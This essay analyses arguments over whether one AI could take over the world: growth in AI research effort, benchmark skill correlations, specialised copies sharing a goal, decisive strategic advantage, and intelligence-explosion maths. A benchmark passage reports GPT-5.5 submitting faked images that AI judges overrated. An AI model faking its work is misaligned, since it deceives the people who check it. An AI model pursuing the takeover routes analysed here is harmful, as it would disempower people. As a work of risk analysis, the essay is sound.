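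### How fast the total is growing

Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies is for a single moment, but MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast the number of AIs could grow. Using trends up to early 2025, they estimate that AI developers get about ten times more out of the same hardware each year, and that the hardware available for running AIs grows about 2.5-fold. Together these would let the number of AIs at a fixed level of ability grow 25-fold a year, compared with at most 4% for the number of human researchers.

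In percentages, that is 2,400% against 4%, which is the basis for their claim that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster. The ratio compares growth rates and doesn't measure how much research AIs are doing. But even if AIs did only a thousandth as much research as people, at these rates they would catch up in a little over two years. The 7,000 copies from the GPT-4 example would become more than 100 million in three years if their developer's hardware and software kept pace with the trend.

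The trend can't continue forever. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow by another factor of 10,000 before electricity and other limits stop them. After that, growth would depend on better software, and they give roughly even odds that AIs doing AI research would keep making such improvements faster and faster. They therefore work out two scenarios for the ten years after AIs match the research effort of all humans:

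| | Cautious scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI research effort | 5-fold a year | 25-fold a year |
| Total growth over ten years | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |
| Growth of human researchers | 4% a year | 4% a year |

Technology advances more slowly than research effort grows, because the easy discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects and calculate that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over a decade to produce what would normally be a century's worth of progress. The cautious scenario gives more than 300 years' worth.

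This result depends on the model. The economist Phil Trammell pointed out to MacAskill and Moorhouse that progress might rise only with the logarithm of research effort, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the rate of progress. This could happen if most of the remaining work consisted of experiments that had to be done one after another. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then raise the rate of progress to about 19.6% a year, not much above the 15% needed for a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that the case is then no longer clear, especially if ideas also get harder to find. This is a big concession, because the need to run experiments in sequence would probably slow the development of new weapons or factories.

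We also can't tell from the total amount of AI thinking who controls it. If AIs did a million times as much thinking as people, one master could control all of it, or ten thousand competing owners could each control a share. These figures make it hard to believe that people could keep up with AIs without help, but they don't contradict Grilo.

### Room above human ability

If AI stopped improving at the level of the best humans, an AI trying to take power would have to rely on numbers and speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that it won't stop there. They describe intelligence as skill at predicting the world and steering it towards an outcome, and see no reason why the human brain should be the limit of either.

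*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, supports this with the history of automation. Once computers can do a task, they usually come to do it far better and faster than people. In the board game Go, AI took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and trained by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

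The human brain gives another reason to expect that AI has room to improve. A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts and learn from one lifetime's experience. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that, if the best balance between computation and data is the same for brains as for AI models, a human brain would ideally learn from roughly 10,000 times more data than anyone encounters. Current AI models use computation much less efficiently than brains do. A model that took 10²⁹ operations to reach human ability would have used about 100,000 times as many as a person's brain performs by adulthood. AI models therefore have room to become as efficient as the brain, and probably more efficient.

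How far an AI could surpass humans must differ from task to task. No AI can improve on perfect play in noughts and crosses, and a small error in measuring today's weather ruins a forecast for next month, however clever the forecaster. Go is an unusually favourable case because an AI can play millions of practice games and learn at once whether it won. Persuasion and military strategy offer no such practice, and their outcomes depend partly on luck and on what other people already want. An AI might therefore be far better than humans at designing a weapon but only slightly better at persuading a general to use it.

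In mathematics, at least, AI has solved problems that the best human specialists had failed to solve. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859.

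OpenAI released more than 700 research papers on the same day as the Unique Games proof. The number theorist Frank Calegari called the release a watershed, but he complained in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (2026) that the papers were "atrociously written" and that some were wrong. They also barely touched the central problems of the Langlands program, a vast project linking number theory to other parts of mathematics. These are gaps in one collection of papers, and they may close. The results make it hard to argue that human experts mark the upper limit in mathematics.

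The proofs show much less about whether an AI could take power over people. An AI attempting a takeover would have to overcome resistance and win some people's trust, and a failed attempt would set it back and alert others. An AI doing mathematics can fail without these consequences, and a computer program can often check its finished proof line by line, so nobody has to trust it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to advance fastest in fields like mathematics, where reasoning needs no experiments, so the proofs are consistent both with very uneven AI abilities and with AI that is better at everything. The closest link to power may be computer security, because encryption relies on mathematical problems believed to be hard. But the Unique Games result proves that certain problems are hard, which doesn't break any codes.

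### From being cleverer to being in charge

Dung's argument sets out what has to be true for greater ability to end in human disempowerment. It has four substantive premises:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they can build it, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
4. Some of that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.

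The first premise is about capability. Dung counts an AI as "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed if it tried, just as Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating an ordinary player at chess. The last step of the argument, from trying to succeeding, is then true by definition, so the first premise has to cover everything that might stop an AI, including armies, off switches and other AIs.

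Dung accepts it, arguing that humans dominate other mammals because of their superior minds, and that an AI with a similar advantage over humans would normally be able to dominate them. Dung thinks superiority in only some fields that bring power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion, could be enough. This conflicts with Grilo's view that a conqueror has to be close to the best in every relevant field. As for the date, Dung expects the computation available for training to grow about ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100, and sees no important ability that has failed to improve with scale.

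These reasons make it plausible that an AI would have a serious chance of winning, but Dung's definition requires that it would win. If two AIs each want to rule alone and both try, at most one can succeed, so they can't both be "capable" of single-agent takeover in Dung's sense, however intelligent they are. Whether an AI meets the definition therefore depends partly on its capability relative to its rivals, which is Grilo's main concern.

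Dung's comparison with animals has itself drawn objections. In a 2015 interview, Bostrom said that intelligence accounts for human power over other animals, and gave the example of gorillas, whose fate depends on what people do. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, replies that the example illustrates helplessness but doesn't establish which abilities would put people in that position. Brock reasonably demands an explanation of what the machine could accomplish and how that would give it power over people who oppose it. Yudkowsky's usual answer is that a beginner facing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. But the beginner knows this from the program's record in earlier games, and no AI has a record of taking power.

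Katz's comparison with early humans is right about how long they took to dominate other species. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and for most of that time it was a fairly rare animal. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and cities came later. So if AI were clever but harmless for decades, that wouldn't prove it would stay harmless.

The jump in intelligence that Katz describes is a poor explanation for farming and cities, though, because human brains had changed little for tens of thousands of years beforehand. Instead, the population grew, and people passed on and combined what they knew. If AI follows the same pattern, the danger comes from many copies pooling their knowledge, which is much closer to Karnofsky's picture than to Bostrom's lone superintelligence. History is also an uncertain guide to takeover by a single agent, because humans became dominant as a species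 and no individual ever ruled the planet.

Colbourn preferred a closer precedent, the fate of our extinct relatives. A commenter under *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that humans are the last survivors of perhaps a dozen upright, highly social, human-like species, and that we outcompeted the others. Those species were clever too, which makes them a better comparison than gorillas. But people can, at least for now, inspect the insides of AI systems, choose how to train them and decide how many there will be, while Neanderthals had no such control over *Homo sapiens*.

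Grilo replied to Katz that humans use only 19.6 of the roughly 2,800 terawatts that all living things use. This treats energy use as a measure of power, which has some merit. Quanta Magazine's *How Humanity Amplified Life's Quest for Energy* (2025) describes the need for energy as a limit on all life, and notes that the biosphere's greenhouse effect keeps the planet around 30 degrees Celsius warmer than it would otherwise be. People have changed the temperature by far less, so if power means having a physical effect on the world, other organisms have much more of it than humans do.

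But nothing steers that effect. Plants take in several times as much energy as people use, yet they can't stop anyone from cutting down a forest. Energy use also reflects the results of human power more than its source. Most of the 19.6 terawatts goes through engines, furnaces and power grids. Eight billion brains direct all of this on 20 watts each, or 0.16 terawatts altogether, which is less than 1% of the human total. Hunter-gatherers, who had no engines or power grids, had already outlasted every other human species.

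### A mathematician tests the arguments

Mathematicians have had more reason than most people to think about AI overtaking them. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked its president to declare an AI "emergency". Jacob Tsimerman went further, announcing immediately after he received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed and was very worried that AI could kill everyone.

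Tsimerman then asked Timothy Gowers, who won the same medal in 1998, to join the scientific advisory panel of his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He is not an expert on AI, and until recently he worried more about climate change. He had avoided the subject partly because he feared where it would lead. He wondered how he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it.

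Gowers divides the debate into layers. The bottom layer is the objections that occur to people when they first hear about the risk, the next is the standard replies, the next is the replies to those, and so on. He now thinks his own objections were mostly from the bottom layer. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected and useful for organising his thoughts. He still doesn't share their confidence, and writes that he is far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position. His change of mind is modest evidence that the case holds up better on a careful reading than its critics suggest, but it doesn't provide a probability, and Gowers says his thoughts on the subject are probably not original.

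His main objection used to be that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He made this argument in a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released. The objection concerned motive, so it gave no reason to think that an AI that did want power would be too weak to take it.

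## Whether one AI could outperform every specialist

How well Grilo's argument from specialisation holds up depends on how strongly the relevant skills are correlated. The table shows the results of a toy calculation, which neither Grilo nor Grunewald made. It assumes that each of the eight skills on Grunewald's list follows a bell curve, and that every pair of skills has the same correlation, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly correlated). The results are the chances that a randomly chosen individual is in the top 0.1% at all eight.

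| Correlation between each pair of skills | Chance of being in the top 0.1% at all eight | Expected number among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10²⁴ | Practically none |
| 0.5 | About 2 in 10 million | More than 1,000 |
| 0.9 | About 1 in 8,000 | About 1 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |

Grilo's word "astronomically" fits only the first row. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is more than 10¹⁷ times as large as in that row. Real skills may be less closely linked at the very top, where people have specialised for years, and the chance would then be lower than the table shows.

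Once several AIs beat every person at all eight skills, a would-be ruler's serious competitors are the other AIs, and there may be only a handful of those. With five equally good AIs and eight unrelated skills, the chance that one of them is the best at everything is

5 × (1/5)⁸ = 1 in 78,125

With perfectly correlated skills, it is a certainty. Neither figure tells us how far ahead the winner would be, though.

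Specialists can be worth using even when someone else is better at their job. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in court. Economists call this comparative advantage. So a world full of specialised AIs wouldn't prove that no generalist could outperform them all, since the generalist's time might be worth more on other tasks.

### Do AI abilities rise together?

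Psychologists have known for a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers now look for the same pattern in AI by checking whether a single "general factor" accounts for most of the differences between models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. They usually find that it does. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites work by Ilić and Gignac on 591 language models and twelve tests, where the average correlation between tests was 0.73. Using that correlation in the toy calculation would put the chance of reaching the top 0.1% at all eight skills at about 1 in 90,000.

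Newer studies also find that one factor explains most of the variation in AI models' scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), which covers 83 models and six creative domains, the figure was 81.5%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, though some of its correlations may be based on as few as five models.

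An earlier study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found an average correlation of 0.56 and three separate abilities rather than one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes disagreements over the number of abilities partly to changes in which AI systems researchers were testing. *One Capability or Many?* used 421 model configurations to examine whether tests based on paid work measure anything beyond general ability. Its two methods, one based on the structure of the scores and one on prediction, gave different answers.

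The choice of models affects how strongly benchmark scores correlate, because newer models tend to be better at everything. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But it warns that a wide range of release dates pushes these figures up. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

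This is Grilo's point about children in statistical form. If children of all ages take a set of tests, their skills will look closely linked because the older ones do better at nearly everything, even if those of the same age differ a lot in what they are best at. An AI trying to take power would mostly face rivals of its own generation, so we need the correlation among those. If release date accounted for half of the variation in every skill (a made-up figure), an overall correlation of 0.73 would leave

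(0.73 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.46

among models of the same date. The chance in the toy calculation would then fall from 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 15 million. The published correlations therefore support Grunewald's observation that AI skills improve together, but Grilo never denied that.

The Epoch Capabilities Index can't settle the matter either, because it puts every model and benchmark on a single scale by design. Epoch AI builds it by combining 41 benchmarks into one number per model, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. The fact that this number predicts a model's individual scores well is better evidence.

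Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed scores without assuming a single scale. The largest component was a general ability, to which every benchmark counted positively, and it accounted for about half of the variation. The second, "Claudiness", was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored highly on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but bad at vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Grilo expects this kind of specialisation between rivals, but it is small compared with the general component.

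Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. AI has fit each description at different times. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but useless for anything else, whereas early large language models beat specialised systems at many language tasks without special training for them.

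The two worlds would produce similar benchmark scores but different prospects for a takeover. In the deep world, a developer who pulled ahead would lead in every skill at once. In the contingent world, each skill would cost money to develop, so rivals with different priorities would lead in different areas unless one could outspend the rest on everything. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as some, though not very strong, evidence for the contingent world.

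### Uneven results

OpenAI found that the coding agents that help its researchers build new models perform much better at some tasks than at others, and published the figures on 18 November 2026 in *Research acceleration*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October the agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

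This gap is weaker evidence for specialisation than it looks, because one job may be harder than the other. A human engineer might also find it easier to watch a training run than to write that code. Grilo's premise is that a specialist would beat the generalist at the harder job, but neither percentage compares the agents with a specialist.

The agents are also improving quickly. Their success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better delegation could explain part of the rise.

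AI agents seem to be weak at research judgement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tentatively reports that such research is still hard for leading agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

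The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the first two results below, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the third.

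| Date | Best AI agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

An AI that fails at almost three in five freelance projects is nowhere near the best at everything. But the top score rose more than 16-fold in 13 months, and general-purpose models produced the recent gains. If specialisation were essential, it would be surprising to see one general model get so far on a test this varied. (An overall score could still rise because of big gains in only some of the 23 fields.)

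High general scores don't guarantee good work in a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where Hong works. None met the organisation's standard for employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's Capabilities Index.

Robotics allows a more direct comparison between generalists and specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's results on RoboDojo, a test in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 outperformed the other leading general models and most of the AI systems that engineers had built specifically to control robots. This counts against the idea that specialists always win. But Fable 5.2 did not outperform every specialist, and Grilo's argument only requires specialists to stay ahead in some skill that is necessary for a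 takeover.

Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model than Fable 5.2 from the same company, Anthropic, is still slightly ahead of it on two tests where a judge rates finished pieces of work, and Mowshowitz prefers Opus for editing. So the leading models still differ in what they are best at, though by far less than human professionals do.

### One AI as a team of specialists

In titotal's example, a relay team of specialists beats the best triathlete. One AI could be the relay team if it or its developer made eight copies of the model and trained each further in a different skill. If the extra training made the engineering copy worse at persuasion, that wouldn't matter much, because another copy would do the persuading. This objection is the most serious problem for Grilo's argument, because it accepts that specialists beat generalists and still ends with one AI that is good at everything.

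People also get the benefits of specialisation by forming companies and states, so an AI with many specialised copies is better compared with a state than with a person. The biggest states are much closer to dominance than Musk with his 0.54%. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. But no state today is more powerful than all the others combined, so having a specialist for every job is not enough by itself for dominance.

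Simple AI teams already exist. In the July round of the Remote Labor Index, one agent did the work while a second checked the result as a demanding client would, and sent it back until it was good enough or the budget ran out. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety thinks this helped turn extra spending into better work.

The same round exposed a weakness in such teams. When the Center tried AI judges instead of human ones, the AI judges overrated the success of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images, and a judge could only catch this by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. An AI that relied on specialised copies would have to judge their work, and a model that is bad at a job may also be bad at checking it. Better models may overcome this, but if they don't, the AI might not find out until it attempts a takeover.

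By Arbel and colleagues' test, the team is one agent if its members want the same outcome and don't mind which of them gets the power. AIs with a common origin can still fail this test. Two copies that each want to be in charge can't both get their way, and copies of a commercial assistant that serve different customers may even negotiate against each other. To act as one agent, the copies need a goal about the world rather than about themselves, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

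Specialisation could give an AI's copies different goals, because training can change what a model tries to do as well as what it can do. A copy that spent months learning to break into computers might end up with different aims from one that learned to win people's trust. An AI that foresaw this could give its copies different instructions, tools and notes without changing the underlying model, but it might then lose some of the gains from specialising. If one general ability matters most, the copies would need little extra training, so the AI would lose less and could more easily keep their goals the same.

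If the copies share a goal, the fourth step of Grilo's argument fails, because together they form one agent that can be close to the best at everything even though no single copy is. If they don't, they are separate agents, each without most of the skills it would need to rule alone, and his conclusion that there would be no single winner still holds. People wouldn't necessarily be safer in that case, since the specialists could still work together against them, as rival companies can when they fix prices.

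Grilo's bound of 0.001% is hard to defend on specialisation alone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, within ten years, some AI has a full set of specialised copies with a common goal. The chance that such a team then outweighs everyone else would have to be below 0.01%, or one in 10,000, to stay within the bound. The need for specialists can't justify a probability that low, because the team already has them. The justification would have to be that the team's rivals could train specialised copies of their own.

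## Whether one AI could get far enough ahead of its rivals

If its rivals can also train teams of specialised copies, an AI needs a large lead over all of them to rule alone. How large a lead it can get depends mostly on how fast AI improves, because a head start of a few months produces a larger gap in capability when progress is faster.

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group guide to that chapter, summarises the reasoning. Leading technology projects have often been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI took decades to get from human level to superintelligence, the runner-up would be at nearly the same stage as the leader, but if it took weeks, the leader could finish before the runner-up had properly started. A runner-up that had started could still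 be far behind when the leader finished, because progress would be fastest at the end.

Bostrom also thought that an AI would be more likely than a group of humans to use such a lead to take over. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years and didn't try to conquer the world. One commenter on the guide, drawing on Bostrom's point about risk aversion, suggested that the US would have refused a gamble with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, but an AI might accept it.

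### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson calls this scenario a "local" intelligence explosion. In his description, quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a small team with resources "tiny on a global scale" finds one big innovation in AI software and applies it to its own system, which then races ahead.

Hanson doubts that innovation works like this. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says he thinks most of it consists of many small advances and a few bigger ones. He adds that academic progress, measured by citations per paper, isn't "lumpy" in any field. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. If progress comes in thousands of small steps, no team is likely to find most of them, and each team can pick up what the others publish, sell or leak.

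In the same conversation, Hanson said human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks far too late. His point about small steps doesn't depend on that date, but it rules out only one route to a big lead. A project could also gain a big lead by taking small steps slightly faster than everyone else for long enough.

In KatjaGrace's guide, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. Budgets have grown a lot since 2014, and a company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold jump, because in both cases the budget times the jump is $10 trillion.

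A commenter objected that a project wouldn't need to match the whole economy if it could match the armies or steal what others produce. Christiano replied that governments were much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing the world's assets.

### Kokotajlo's reply

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts that progress might be gradual and spread across many projects. He assumes that the arrival of advanced AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he gives at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chooses to.

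He argues that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others. But if history ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead, and technology projects sometimes have leads that long.

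People often object that such a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answers with a toy model in which each project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. As a made-up example, suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a year and hides them all, while nine rivals make 10 each and publish half. The leader gains its 12 secret discoveries and 45 public ones, for a total of 57, while each rival gains 5 secret ones and the same 45, for a total of 50. The leader moves seven discoveries further ahead of each rival that year, even though it made only 12 of the 102 discoveries.

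This is a good answer to the objection, but it works only if the leader keeps its secrets and can still pay its bills. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He expects AI to speed up research much more than it speeds up spying, because the spies and the institutions they infiltrate would still be human. But AI could also speed up copying, and someone with stolen code, or even just a finished product to study, starts with more clues than the inventor had.

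He points out that DeepMind lost about a billion dollars a year without its parent company closing it. Such losses are harder to sustain if rivals are selling their inventions in a booming economy and spending the proceeds on more computers. A developer can avoid this problem by selling access to a model while keeping its inner workings secret, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Kokotajlo also considers whether the other projects would unite against the leader. He thinks they would find it harder to share AI research than to organise a trade embargo, and says a successful coalition would be another project with a decisive advantage. The second point defends his claim about projects but doesn't support the case for single-agent takeover, because a coalition of companies or countries is not one agent.

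His historical comparison also slightly overstates the leader's advantage. A country 30 years ahead would have had the ships and aircraft as well as the designs, whereas an AI project might have only the designs.

Still, Kokotajlo's 30% estimate is hard to reconcile with Grilo's bound of 0.001%. Someone who accepted the 30% and gave a 10% chance to Kokotajlo's fast-moving world arriving within ten years would put the chance of a project gaining a potentially decisive lead at 3%. To keep the overall probability below 0.001%, they would have to think that such a lead ends with one person or AI outweighing everyone else less than once in 3,000 times.

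### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design an even better machine. That machine could do the same, until "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern version that needs no new hardware. AI systems take over more of the research and development (R&D) that improves AI, which is like hiring more researchers. This larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further. Better software can be used in research almost immediately, whereas better chips often take years of manufacturing and construction. Once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's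 computers could do the work of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

Good ideas also get harder to find, so more researchers don't guarantee faster progress. Chan and colleagues use a number, r, to compare the growth of the AI workforce with the growing difficulty of the research. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed research, after about a year and a half AI progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

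The evidence for r is thin, and several obstacles might slow or prevent an explosion. Experiments need computing power, and if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. Training time might also slow progress, since a full run can take three months or more. Some tasks may also resist automation, though nobody has good data on which ones.

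Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one.
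3. One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times as fast.
4. Energy, money and the laws of physics impose limits, as they have on the shrinking of transistors.
5. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tests.

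The third objection seems the most serious, because it applies however clever the AI researchers are. The second matters too, but an estimate of r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* says falling research productivity would seem to severely undercut forecasts of explosive growth. It also reports Erdil and Besiroglu's counterargument that growth can still explode if the returns to research fall slowly enough.

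The fifth depends on the choice of scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the example of chess ratings, which are logarithms of playing strength. A program whose rating rises by the same amount every year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. So the same progress is linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another.

Thorstad also criticises the growth model in *Superintelligence*, in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 18 months. The model assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it gets smarter. Bostrom supported this assumption by supposing that computers had doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the research effort needed to keep chips improving rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. This is a strong objection to Bostrom's argument for an extremely fast rise, but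 it doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration. A leader might need only six or seven more doublings than its rivals to get far enough ahead.

### How a lead grows

Suppose the leader and the follower both double their capability every T months, and the follower is L months behind. The leader is then

2^(L/T)

times as capable as the follower. The table shows the result for a six-month gap.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
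|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.6 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

These ratios compare the leader with a single follower. If five rivals were all six months behind and their capabilities simply added up, a leader with a nine-month doubling time would have less than a third of their combined total. With a one-month doubling time, it would have about 13 times the total. In either case, the ratio stays the same as long as the doubling time does.

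That changes if growth speeds up as capability rises. Ord describes a toy model from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers make computers faster and therefore work faster themselves. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If s is the time the leader has left before that point, its capability is proportional to 1/s. The follower's is proportional to 1/(s + L), so the leader's advantage is

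(s + L) ÷ s = 1 + L/s

L stays the same while s shrinks towards zero, so the ratio grows without limit. For a follower six months behind:

| Time left on the leader's curve | Leader's next doubling takes | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | About 2 weeks | 7 times |
| 1 day | 12 hours | About 180 times |

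For most of the four years, the lead looks harmless. It also grows more slowly than the first table might suggest. When the leader's next doubling takes one month, its advantage is only fourfold. A six-month gap would produce a 64-fold advantage only if the leader had doubled every month for the whole six months, and neither developer was growing that fast six months earlier.

No real process can finish infinitely many doublings. Ord shows that, when progress comes in steps, a growth curve can go vertical only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero fast enough. If training a new model always takes at least a few weeks, for example, growth may accelerate for a while but will then settle into a fast, steady rate of doubling. The leader's advantage would rise to 2^(L/T), where T is the new, shorter doubling time, and stop there. If AI later approached a ceiling, the follower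 would catch up, so the leader would have only a limited time to use its advantage. Ord still thinks that self-improving AI makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

The meaning of "64 times as capable" is also unclear. The easiest interpretation is that the leader can do 64 times as much research. That wouldn't necessarily give it 64 times as much power, just as a country with 64 times as many scientists as its enemy wouldn't necessarily win a war.

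### What the model leaves out

The model treats L as fixed, but copying and theft can shorten it. If every secret leaked after three months, a six-month lead would shrink to three months, and with monthly doublings the leader's advantage would fall from 64-fold to eightfold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But a thief still needs enough computing power to run what it steals.

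Shared suppliers can narrow or widen the gap. If the same factories make chips for every developer, better chips help all of them, but a leader with more income can buy more chips. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes two ways this could happen without an intelligence explosion. A widely used AI can collect data that makes it better and therefore more widely used. A profitable AI can pay for more computers, which make it more profitable, even when rivals are fairly free to copy the technology. These advantages would build up in a company or a country, and it would take further argument to show that they would belong to one AI.

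Diminishing returns lengthen T. They would slow the leader first, because it would run out of easy discoveries while the follower could still copy the ones the leader had already made.

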